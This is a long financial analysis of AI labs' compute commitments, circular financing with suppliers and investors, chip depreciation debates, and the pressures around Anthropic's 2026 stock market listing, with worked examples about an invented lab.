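Companies report the sales they have already secured as remaining performance obligations. Anthropic had $10.8 billion in such obligations at the end of June, Kahn reports. This includes advance payments for services Anthropic has not yet delivered and other sales under contracts that customers cannot cancel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). The $10.8 billion equals about two months of sales at the third quarter's rate, or 15% of the compute payments due by September 2027.

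Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, stresses that labs must pay for compute even if demand never appears, which is true of the firm contracts. But $10.8 billion is a poor forecast of Anthropic's sales, because most customers keep buying without a long contract. The company sold $17 billion of services in the third quarter alone.

Anthropic's net revenue retention, which Rijo reports was about 900% in September, is better evidence of loyalty. This measure normally compares a group of customers' current spending with the same group's spending a year earlier. Anthropic's existing customers were therefore spending about nine times as much in total, even counting those who had left. The figure can be high even if many customers left, and it covers a year in which businesses were rapidly adopting AI agents.

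Some of the revenue is less secure. Cape Fear Advisors found an estimate in the filing that customers who had broken Anthropic's usage policy provided 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or up to $2.3 billion. Anthropic would lose future sales to these customers if it cut them off.

Anthropic is trying to reduce the mismatch by offering businesses lower token prices if they sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend. Suppose a customer would probably spend $10 million a year but might leave. If it commits to $8 million a year for three years, Anthropic gives up $6 million of expected sales and secures $24 million. But to cover the payments due under its own contracts by September 2027, Anthropic would need about $101 billion of signed sales for that year, more than nine times the total it had signed for all future years as of June.

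Until then, Anthropic has to rely on its cash to cover the risk. If its revenue only just paid for its costs other than compute, the cash and investments it held in September would cover its compute payments until about April 2028. That would give it time to respond to a sudden fall in demand, though many of its contracts run well into the 2030s.

### The cost of reserving too little

A lab that signs only small contracts avoids this danger but may have to turn customers away. Suppose Larch, the invented lab, must reserve compute for next year. Each unit of compute brings in $2 million of sales and costs $1 million if Larch reserves it now, or $1.5 million at short notice. Demand will be either 100 or 200 units.

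| Sales minus compute, $ million | Demand for 100 units | Demand for 200 units |
|---|---|---|
| Larch reserves 100 and can rent more | 100 | 150 |
| Larch reserves 100 and cannot rent more | 100 | 100 |
| Larch reserves 200 | 0 | 200 |

If both levels of demand are equally likely and Larch can rent more compute, the small order earns $125 million on average and the large one earns $100 million. The large order is better only if the chance of strong demand is above two-thirds. That threshold falls to one-half if Larch can't rent more, and to one-third if the customers it turns away also take $100 million of future profit to a rival.

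Averages leave out the risk of bankruptcy. If Larch also has $50 million in salaries to pay and only $40 million in the bank, the large order will bankrupt it when demand is weak. A careful manager might refuse that order even if strong demand seemed very likely.

Anthropic's third quarter resembled the top right of the table: short-term compute reduced its profit but let it serve the extra customers.

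### How Amodei and Altman describe the choice

In February 2026, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had not bought as much compute as its growth seemed to justify because overestimating revenue could bankrupt it. If revenue kept rising tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute for that year and revenue was only $800 billion, "no hedge on Earth" could save it. Because contracts last for years, he put the total commitment at $5 trillion. The Decoder read the interview as a criticism of OpenAI for not really understanding the risks it was taking.

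At a conference in December 2025, Amodei also acknowledged the opposite risk, that a shortage of compute could send customers to competitors. He said Anthropic plans around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, which it expects actual growth to exceed about nine times in ten.

In November 2025 Sam Altman wrote that a shortage of compute was "more significant and more likely" than a surplus, according to CIOL. As evidence, he said OpenAI was already limiting how much customers could use its models and delaying new features. He expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, partly from consumer devices and robots that OpenAI had not yet released, Malay Mail (2025) reports.

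Both men could be right about their own companies. Altman's argument is like the version of Larch's choice in which lost customers never return. Amodei's argument depends on how much cash a lab has when demand is lower than expected. But Altman was relying partly on products with no sales record, which makes his revenue forecast harder to trust.

The ratio of commitments to run-rate revenue is a rough measure of each company's caution. OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of planned spending was about 70 times its run rate in November 2025, although much of that spending was not under contract. Its September 2026 forecast of $750 billion was about 15 times its $50 billion run rate. Anthropic's signed commitments were about 12 times its run rate at the end of 2025 and 11 times in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic has signed hundreds of billions of dollars of new contracts since Amodei described his cautious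 approach, but its sales have grown just as fast.

That is only partly reassuring, because high growth rates become harder to sustain as a company gets larger. The no-growth scenario supports Amodei's claim better, since Anthropic could meet its fixed payments through 2030 even if revenue stayed at the October run rate. Outsiders still can't check what growth rate he puts at the 10th percentile.

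### Ways out of a commitment

A lab that cannot afford its contracts has several options before bankruptcy, and each puts the loss on different people.

Cancelling is the cheapest option for the lab if the contract allows it. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to give up SpaceX's compute first, because that contract has the highest monthly bill and is the easiest to exit. SpaceX would then have to find another customer for its chips. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue.

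Anthropic has less freedom to cancel its other contracts, because many of their conditions depend on whether a supplier can obtain financing, buildings or permits, which Anthropic does not control. Ending the terminable and conditional contracts would also save very little before October 2027, because almost none of the money owed under them is due by then.

Reselling unused compute can still leave a lab with a large loss. If Anthropic could rent out $10 billion of capacity for only $6 billion, it would lose $4 billion. SpaceX rents some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, so there is a market. But a lab would need the right to resell, and prices would probably be low if demand for AI had fallen everywhere and other labs were selling too.

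Suppliers may agree to renegotiate if they would lose more from a lab's bankruptcy. They could accept later payments or a smaller order, perhaps in return for shares, and would then bear part of the loss. Broadcom has a particular reason to renegotiate because it has guaranteed much of the debt behind Anthropic's chips. Epoch AI puts Broadcom's maximum exposure on one financing at $29 billion.

Raising capital by selling new shares leaves existing shareholders with a smaller percentage of the company. In the price-war scenario, Anthropic would need about $58 billion more to get through 2030. For that money, new investors would receive about 4% of the company at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, or 16% at $300 billion. A price war would probably reduce the valuation, so Anthropic would need to raise the money when its share price was low.

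Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho report that Altman and Amodei both argue that each model pays for itself. If so, it seems a lab could cut research, stop training new models and use the surplus to pay its bills.

Fixed contracts make cutting research a much less effective way to save money. Anthropic would still owe the same amount for its chips, so the immediate saving would come mostly from researchers' pay. To save more, it would have to use the spare chips to serve paying customers or rent them out. Its sales could also fall within months, because most of its revenue comes from recent models. Employees would bear the immediate loss, and shareholders would lose later if sales fell. The cuts could also include safety work.

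### The optimists' case

Optimists can point to revenue growth. The combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to an estimate by You and Bye. They think revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many businesses have barely begun to use existing models.

The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first three months of the year and took about four months to double again. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have caused a temporary burst, as ChatGPT did in 2023. OpenAI's run rate grew more than tenfold that year, then threefold in 2024. Another burst would depend on what future models can do, so past growth rates are weak evidence for revenue in 2029.

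Falling unit costs are the other main reason for optimism. Anthropic's compute cost per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025, according to Parekh, to 58 cents in the third quarter of 2026, even after an increase that quarter. At 58 cents, $117 billion of compute a year would support about $202 billion of sales, two and a half times the October run rate. Sales of that size seem achievable for a company whose run rate grew about ninefold in ten months.

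More efficient models would let the same chips serve more customers. But if rivals become more efficient too, competition may force Anthropic to pass the savings on to customers through lower prices. Anthropic would then need much more usage to earn the same revenue, and could end up close to the price-war scenario even though its technology had improved.

Epoch AI's study of the nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's US building plan offers some evidence that labs can keep raising money. Anthropic's run rate was below $9 billion when it announced the plan. Investors still lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, though at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the guaranteed debt. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to limit compute growth in the near term.

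That finding is about whether labs can get data centres built, and Anthropic still has to make the payments that repay the debt. Lenders can also become more cautious. In October Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. His company competes with those borrowers, so he has an interest in the matter. If he is right, some of Anthropic's newer suppliers may fail to build what they have promised, which would reduce Anthropic's bills but also leave it with less compute to sell.

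## How to trace money between labs, suppliers and investors

The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, seven technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of them at the offering price of $83. The buyers were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, the memory maker Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Five of the seven sell chips or computing to Anthropic, directly or through partners, so some of their money will return to them as sales. This is circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products.

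Gibson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO puts AI’s circular money machine on trial* that Nigel Green, who runs the financial advice firm deVere, warned before the listing that it would pass this "loop" on to ordinary investors. The loop exists, but suppliers provided only about 22% of the $117.6 billion that Anthropic raised before fees. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of that money, so their purchases reduced what Anthropic can ask them for later.

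Anthropic kept about $117 billion after fees, $32 billion more than the cash test assumed. With that extra money, it would run out of cash in the price-war scenario around August 2030 instead of March.

### Mapping a lab's partners

A reader can map a lab's ties by checking whether each partner supplies its compute, sells or buys its models, owns its shares, lends it money or competes with it. Anthropic's prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

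| Partner | Supplier | Sells Claude | Stake after the listing | Lender | Customer | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | 14.6% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | 13.4% | Up to $10 billion more on request | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes, total not published | None known | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes, mostly through cloud companies | No | About 0.9% | None known | Unclear | Partly, with its own models |
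| SpaceX | Yes | No | None known | None known | Unclear | Yes, through xAI |

The percentages come from Cape Fear Advisors. Suppliers hold non-voting shares, so a large stake gives them a claim on profits but no general voting rights.

The next step is to compare a partner's investment in the lab with what the lab has promised to pay that partner. Amazon had invested about $13 billion in Anthropic by mid-2026, with $8.0 billion through convertible notes and $5.0 billion in shares. That is 12% of the $110 billion minimum that Anthropic must pay under its cloud contract with Amazon. According to Zinner, Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic meets targets for compute capacity. Even if Amazon provides the full amount, Anthropic would need to get about three-quarters of the minimum from other sources.

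Broadcom's arrangement is more circular. It leases chips to Anthropic, owns $1 billion of its shares and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of some of the rent. Rijo found that Anthropic cannot draw any of the $42 billion as cash. If Anthropic used the full amount, the notes would cover about a third of the $125.2 billion in rent it expects to pay over five years, and Broadcom would still be owed that third after supplying the chips.

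Finding all these ties requires reading both sides' filings. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counted 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and data centre hosts, and found that both parties named each other in only four. Anthropic's prospectus did not mention the cloud company Akamai, although Akamai had disclosed an $11.6 billion contract with Anthropic. The prospectus's section on related parties is of limited help because it covers holders of voting shares, and the largest investor-suppliers hold non-voting shares.

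A map of OpenAI's ties has to rely on its partners' filings and announcements.

| Partner | What it supplies | Stake in OpenAI | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $250 billion of cloud computing | About 27% in October 2025, before later funding rounds | Sells OpenAI's models and develops rival ones |
| Nvidia | Chips, mostly through cloud companies | $30 billion investment agreed in February 2026 | Also invests in Anthropic |
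| AMD | Chips for up to 6 gigawatts | None known | OpenAI can earn up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Oracle | About $300 billion of cloud computing | None known | Borrows to build the data centres |
| Amazon | $138 billion of cloud computing | Up to $50 billion agreed in February 2026, with $15 billion paid first | Sells some OpenAI models and competes with others |

The AMD deal lets a lab take a stake in its supplier, the reverse of the usual arrangement. OpenAI can buy AMD shares for one cent each as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. All the shares OpenAI could buy would be worth $96 billion at the final target price of $600.

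### Following $10 billion around the loop

Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of new shares in a lab. The lab spends all the money on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $4 billion to make and will last five years.

| Step | Chipmaker's accounts, $ billion | Lab's accounts, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| The chipmaker buys shares | Cash −10, investments +10 | Cash +10, shareholders' equity +10 |
| The lab buys chips | Cash +10, revenue +10, cost of revenue −4 | Cash −10, equipment +10 |
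| The lab uses the chips for a year | No entry | Depreciation expense −2 |

The chipmaker reports $6 billion of gross profit, but it has the $10 billion it started with, minus the $4 billion it spent making the chips. In effect, it has exchanged chips for shares. If the lab fails and the shares become worthless, the chipmaker writes off $10 billion. Its overall loss is $4 billion, but it reports the $6 billion profit first and the $10 billion write-off possibly years later.

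Now suppose the lab uses the chips to sell $15 billion of AI services to businesses. This money comes from outside the two companies, and the lab can buy its next chips without the chipmaker's help. The chipmaker's first-year revenue is the same in both versions, so an investor cannot tell them apart from its income statement. The lab's cash flow statement is more useful for this.

Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026 after it paid for its compute, so the money from its customers was enough to pay its suppliers.

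OpenAI was in a weaker position in 2025. According to Cape Fear Advisors, its leaked accounts show that close to half of its $34 billion in costs, or roughly $17 billion, went to Microsoft. That was more than OpenAI's total revenue of $13.07 billion, so it could keep buying at that rate only if investors kept funding it. About 9% of the revenue came from two of its shareholders, Microsoft and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Even if those sales are real, they are weaker evidence of demand than sales to unconnected customers.

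### When a loop becomes misleading

A supplier's revenue is real if the supplier delivers something the customer wants at a price an unconnected buyer would pay, even if the supplier also funds the customer. But investors should expect some of that revenue to disappear if the funding stops.

The accounts would mislead if the two sides inflated their prices. Suppose the chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares worth $7 billion, and the lab pays $10 billion for chips worth $7 billion. Neither gains anything, but the chipmaker reports $3 billion of sales that don't reflect demand for its chips. US accounting rules try to prevent this by making a supplier subtract payments to a customer from revenue, unless it receives something of equal value in return. Under these rules, AMD has to deduct the value of the shares it gives OpenAI from its sales, as it would a discount.

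Secret terms are another danger, because if the chipmaker privately promised to take back unsold chips, it might not have made a sale. Disclosed circular deals are a reason to question whether revenue will last, but they are not evidence of fraud.

### The telecoms boom around 2000

In the late 1990s, makers of telephone and internet equipment lent money to young network companies to buy more equipment. Lucent, the largest American manufacturer, had promised customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees by 2000, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. One of those customers, Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more, and Lucent lost a buyer and much of the money it had lent.

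Some companies also broke the rules. In 2004 the SEC accused Lucent of improperly recording about $1.1 billion of revenue in its 2000 financial year, partly by hiding side agreements with customers. The network company Qwest swapped fibre capacity with other carriers and recorded the capacity it provided as immediate sales.

Today's arrangements most closely resemble the telecoms boom where suppliers lend or guarantee debt. Broadcom's $42 billion limit for Anthropic's rent notes is about two-thirds of Broadcom's revenue in the 2025 financial year, a much larger proportion than Lucent's. Broadcom has also guaranteed $29 billion of debt used to finance some of Anthropic's chips, though the two exposures may overlap.

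The comparison works less well for Google, Amazon and Nvidia. All three have large profits from other customers, and they have mostly bought shares in the labs, so the labs never have to repay the money. Demand differs too. Much of the fibre laid in the boom carried no traffic when lenders pulled back, while Anthropic had to rent extra compute in 2026 because it had too little. That shortage is decent evidence of demand in 2026 but weak evidence of demand for the data centres that will open in 2029. Unused AI chips also lose value quickly, though, whereas unused fibre remained useful for decades.

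### Lab promises in suppliers' order backlogs

When a lab signs a firm cloud contract, the supplier reports the lab's compute commitment as part of its remaining performance obligations, often called a backlog. Investors treat a growing backlog as a sign of future sales. Oracle's shares rose 36% in one day in September 2025, after it reported a backlog of $455 billion, up from $138 billion three months earlier. Most of the increase came from OpenAI.

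| Supplier | Backlog | Date | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $523 billion | November 2025 | About 57% |
| Microsoft | $625 billion | December 2025 | About 45% |
| CoreWeave | $55.6 billion | September 2025 | Up to 40% |

Microsoft published its percentage. The other two are estimates from dividing OpenAI's announced contracts by the supplier's backlog. Anthropic's newer contracts have probably made some suppliers less dependent on OpenAI since then, but the risk is still concentrated in the two labs. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) attributes $730.4 billion of signed compute contracts to OpenAI and $671.5 billion to Anthropic. The tally includes some optional spending, so it overstates firm orders.

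A backlog records what customers have promised to pay, whether or not they will have the money. It can also take years to become revenue. Sean points out that Anthropic's minimum commitments set a lower limit on the cloud companies' backlogs, but that Anthropic pays only as they deliver capacity. Oracle has to build data centres before it can bill OpenAI for most of the $300 billion, and it already had more than $100 billion of debt in November 2025. If OpenAI asked to pay later, Oracle would still have to pay its lenders on time.

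### How a lab's valuation raises Amazon's and Google's profits

Amazon's profits rise when investors value Anthropic more highly, even if neither company sells more. Fortune (2026) put Amazon's pre-tax gains from Anthropic at $16.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. According to Amazon's filing, quoted in *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the company added about $50.5 billion for its Anthropic preferred shares in the second quarter. The adjustment in the third quarter was only $39 million.

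While Anthropic was private, Amazon revalued its Anthropic shares only when other investors paid a new price for similar ones. Anthropic raised money at a much higher valuation in May. It kept growing in the third quarter but held no comparable funding round, so Amazon had no new price to use.

Amazon revalues its convertible notes in Anthropic every quarter but records the gains in "other comprehensive income", which increases shareholders' equity without passing through net income. The notes that caused most of Anthropic's net loss therefore did not produce an equally large profit at Amazon.

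Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion at the end of September, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal because the two companies value the notes from different positions, but the reason for the $15.7 billion gap is unclear.

Anthropic's listing will probably make Amazon's profits more volatile, because a company usually has to include changes in the value of listed shares in its net income every quarter. At $83 a share, the preferred shares Amazon held in September would be worth about $44 billion more than their recorded value. But Amazon now owns 1.94 billion Anthropic shares, so each $10 fall in the price would cost it about $19 billion before tax. Google owns 1.77 billion shares and would lose almost $18 billion from the same fall. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has attributed large gains to "a private company" without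 naming it.

These gains bring in no cash until the investor sells. Operating income excludes the gains, so it is the figure to use when judging whether Amazon's or Google's data centres are profitable.

### How long an AI chip lasts

A cloud company has to assume how long its chips will last when it depreciates them. Assuming a longer life lowers the yearly expense and raises profit, at least at first. Suppose a company pays $12 billion for chips that earn $4 billion a year for three years, after paying for electricity and staff. The chips might then become worthless, or earn $2.5 billion a year for three more years.

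| Profit after depreciation, $ billion | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the first three years | 0 | 2 |
| Write-off if the chips are worthless after year three | 0 | −6 |
| **Total if they are worthless** | **0** | **0** |
| Each of years four to six if they keep earning | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total if they keep earning** | **7.5** | **7.5** |

Depreciation affects when investors find out how much the company made, but not the total profit or the cash. With a six-year life, the company reports $6 billion of profit in the first three years and may have to record a loss that cancels all of it at the end of the third.

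Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, made this criticism on X in November 2025. He said large cloud companies were depreciating chips over too many years, given their product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and that by 2028 this would overstate Oracle's profits by 27% and Meta's by 21%. Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares, so he stood to gain if investors agreed with him.

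Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips last that long. It said that A100 chips, released in 2020, were still running at high utilisation. Burry answered that a chip can be in use without being profitable. This distinction is fair because a newer chip may do the same work with far less electricity.

The companies disagree about how long servers last. In January 2025, Amazon cut the estimated useful life of some servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. That same month, Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years. Both companies were buying similar chips, so the estimates clearly involve judgement.

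Prices are better evidence than the age of chips still in use, but the price evidence is mixed. The hourly rent for an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, fell from about $8 in 2023 to between $2 and $3 in late 2025. Amazon cut its own H100 prices by 44% in June 2025. But CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told CNBC in November 2025 that his company had rented out a batch of H100s again at 95% of the original price. In January 2026 Amazon raised its price for reserved blocks of H200s, a slightly newer chip, by about 15%. Resale prices are less informative than rents because few large owners sell used chips publicly.

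Anthropic's contract with SpaceX supports the companies' side. Some of the capacity is at Colossus, a data centre that opened in 2024 with H100s, and Anthropic agreed to pay a lot for it two years later. But compute was scarce in 2026, and scarcity makes old chips more valuable. On this evidence, three years looks too pessimistic, but six years is reasonable only if demand stays strong enough for customers to want chips several generations old.

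When a lab buys cloud services, suppliers carry most of the risk that the chips will become outdated. Anthropic carries more of this risk under its five-year chip leases, because it will owe the same rent even if much better chips come out in the second year.

### The Bank of England's warning

Cloud companies used to pay for data centres mostly out of their profits, but now they also borrow heavily. In late November the Bank of England estimated that the largest of them would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that this is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

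The Bank also put these companies' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. This includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). It is not a forecast of losses. Adding the labs' commitments to it would count some of the same spending twice.

The main concern in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) is that AI financing has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. For example, an insurer might own an Oracle bond, a loan to a data centre developer and shares in Nvidia. All three could lose value if OpenAI spent less than expected, even though they look like separate investments.

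The Bank also reported that AI investment had supported global growth, that spillovers between markets had so far been limited and that British banks were resilient. It warned about how far losses might spread if AI companies disappoint investors, but it did not predict a crash. The warning about losses is more persuasive because many of the contracts depend on a few labs.

### How a partner's trouble could reach a lab

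A supplier in financial trouble may fail to deliver compute. Most of Anthropic's capacity comes from a handful of suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026), though Anthropic can move work between different types of chip. The danger is greatest with small suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors put the yearly value of Anthropic's contracts with each supplier at 1.5% of the supplier's annual revenue for Amazon, 39% for Broadcom, 63% for SpaceX and about 2,300% for Nscale.

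Nscale therefore has to raise far more money than its existing business could support. If lenders refuse, Anthropic may have to turn customers away or rent more short-term compute.

Funding could also disappear when a lab needs it most. Google can defer some of its remaining $10 billion if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon's $15 billion depends on compute milestones, and AMD's last $2.5 billion depends on the delivery and use of its chips. Broadcom's interest rate rises from 9% to 13% on notes issued during a contractual "breach period". These terms would make a bad year worse, but the $27.5 billion from Google, Amazon and AMD is only about 11% of the roughly $249 billion that Anthropic had from its September savings and the listing. OpenAI appears more vulnerable to a loss of funding because it still had large operating losses in early 2026.

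A supplier short of cash might also sell its shares in the lab. The seven companies that bought Anthropic's shares in November did not agree to hold them for a minimum period, although securities law restricts how quickly they can resell them. Heavy selling could lower the share price and make it more costly for Anthropic to raise money or pay employees in shares, though it would not take money from the company directly.

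One lab's financial trouble could affect another through the suppliers they share. If OpenAI could not pay Microsoft or Amazon, those companies might build fewer data centres or demand stricter terms from Anthropic. Lenders might also charge more to finance every AI project. But the suppliers would then need a new customer for the chips OpenAI had stopped using, and Anthropic could probably rent them cheaply if it still had cash.

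## How to judge the pressure from a stock market listing

Anthropic's share price fell as low as $73.85 in its first full week on Nasdaq. On the following Monday, 30 November, it closed at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The company published no quarterly results in between. A listing's effect on a lab depends on how much such swings matter to the people running the lab.

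The pressure also changes once the shares are sold. Before the sale, a lab has to persuade investors to buy, so it wants fast recent growth, a high price and a well-chosen date. Afterwards it has the money, and the pressure comes from quarterly results, the share price, employees who want to sell and shareholders who may sue. A lab could rush out a product in the months before a listing and behave normally afterwards, or the reverse.

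### The months before Anthropic's sale

When Anthropic announced its confidential draft on 1 June 2026, it had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. The announcement set no price and made the sale depend on market conditions. By autumn the press was discussing a valuation of $2 trillion.

Then growth slowed in the third quarter, and technology shares fell sharply in the first week of November. Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) reported on 6 November that investors wanted a lower price and that some thought even $1.5 trillion was at the high end. Some doubted that the sale could go ahead that month.

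Anthropic had a lot to gain from changing investors' minds. It eventually sold about 1.4 billion new shares, including those bought by its suppliers, so each extra dollar on the share price raised about $1.4 billion. Investors were waiting for October's revenue, which Anthropic had left blank in its 2 November filing. It later amended the filing to report a run rate of $81 billion, about 14% higher than a month earlier. One month's sales deserve some suspicion when so much money depends on them, because a lab can raise them with a discount or a well-timed launch.

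Companies sometimes make their accounts look better before a listing. Teoh, Welch and Wong, in *Earnings Management and the Long-Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (1998), sorted newly listed American companies by how far their reported profits exceeded their cash flow. Over the next three years, shares in the most aggressive quarter of companies returned about 20 percentage points less than shares in the most conservative quarter. Anthropic doesn't fit that pattern well. It published an operating loss 17 days before trading began, and its operations had brought in more cash than its accounts showed in profit.

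Anthropic may have described itself differently in order to attract investors. Mowshowitz thinks its prospectus plays down both the danger of advanced AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, because Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. However, lawyers make most prospectuses sound alike, and this one does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

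Anthropic was under less pressure over the listing date than the news coverage suggested. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its third-quarter accounts would have stayed recent enough for a share sale until about the middle of February. Waiting still carried risks. Reuters noted that a delay would probably have increased worries about the whole AI industry, and demand for new listings can disappear quickly.

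Investors paid $83 a share, more than the top of Anthropic's original price range, and the offering grew from 825 million shares to 980 million. That raised $81.3 billion, compared with SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which took the total to $93.5 billion. About $1.9 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares.

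### Trading since the sale

| 2026 | Share price | Approximate value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Offering price | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion |
| Opening trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | Just over $97 | $1.7 trillion |
| Lowest price in the following week | $73.85 | $1.3 trillion |
| Close, 27 November | $91.88 | $1.7 trillion |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | $1.9 trillion |

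*Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) gives the opening price, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives the first close. *周五反弹扭转全周跌势 Anthropic单日涨11%收复发行价* (东方财富网, 2026) reports that the shares closed below the offering price on two days before recovering on 27 November. The valuations assume about 18 billion shares.

Some outlets use a smaller number of shares. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.85% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) valued Anthropic at $1.32 trillion when the shares reached $100, which implies 13.2 billion shares. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are a 14.6% stake, which implies almost the same total. The larger count probably adds shares that employees and others have a right to receive but don't yet hold. Two labs' valuations are comparable only if both count shares the same way.

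At the end of the first day of trading, investors in Anthropic's public offering held shares worth about $16 billion more than they had paid. If Anthropic had charged $97 a share, most of that money would have gone to the company. But a 17% first-day rise is close to the long-run American average, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic was desperate to sell.

After the sale, a lower share price makes paying staff more expensive. To give employees $10 billion of shares, Anthropic would need 120 million shares at $83 but 200 million at $50. Recruits might also prefer a rival whose shares were rising.

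Employees' share sales add to the pressure. Dina (2026) reports in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Lock-up agreements stop insiders from selling most of the rest for a set period. In *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, Moadel (2026) expects the end of these lock-ups to test whether the share price holds, because many more shares will reach the market. Managers therefore have a reason to want good news around those dates, even if they don't plan to sell shares themselves.

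Analysts create another kind of pressure by publishing price targets and, over time, quarterly forecasts. Five analysts who recommended buying Anthropic's shares had an average target of about $116 on the first day of trading, and one had a target of $150. Missing such expectations has no legal consequence, but it can make the share price fall suddenly.

### Other labs' choices

SpaceX was worth just over $1.7 trillion when it listed in June and briefly reached $2.1 trillion that day. Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, reports that SpaceX's value peaked at $2.3 trillion on 6 October and has been volatile since. The share price is a poor measure of xAI, because investors are also valuing rockets and satellite internet. The other businesses give xAI some protection, since a bad quarter for Grok might have little effect on the group's results.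 But SpaceX's managers can move money from AI to rockets if shareholders lose patience with the losses.

OpenAI decided to delay its stock market listing. In June 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Sam Altman might wait until 2027 to seek a valuation of $1 trillion. On 12 September Altman gave a different reason, saying that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of everything happening with safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were moving irresponsibly fast. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that he was happy to do the necessary safety work "as a private company".

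Altman's remark implies that he thinks a listing would make safety work harder, or at least distract from it. The remark is weak evidence of why OpenAI waited, because the report of a possible delay came more than ten weeks before the resignation. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, accepts that the safety fears are valid but wonders whether talking about them is easier than talking about present concerns. OpenAI was also losing far more money than Anthropic in early 2026, so publishing its accounts would have invited an awkward comparison. OpenAI may have waited for all of these reasons.

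OpenAI still faces pressure from investors while it delays its listing. They have put in more than $180 billion, according to Garfinkle, and cannot easily sell. OpenAI will also probably need to raise more money, and Barmann points out that the delay could be unwise if the market for AI shares is worse next year. In November Altman said demand for AI shares far exceeded the supply.

The two Chinese labs have been listed the longest. Zhipu began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share, and MiniMax followed a day later at HK$165. Each raised roughly $600 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic raised. MiniMax's shares doubled on their first day, and by late February both companies were trading at more than five times their offering prices.

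Zhipu and MiniMax show that a lab with very large losses can raise money on the stock market, at least while investors are enthusiastic. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu spent about 1.6 billion yuan on research and development, roughly eight times its revenue of 191 million yuan. But investors who pay for growth rather than current profits may still punish a lab if its growth slows.

### Who can outvote the shareholders

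Shareholders of an ordinary company can elect new directors, who can then replace the chief executive, but the public can't do this at Anthropic. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of share.

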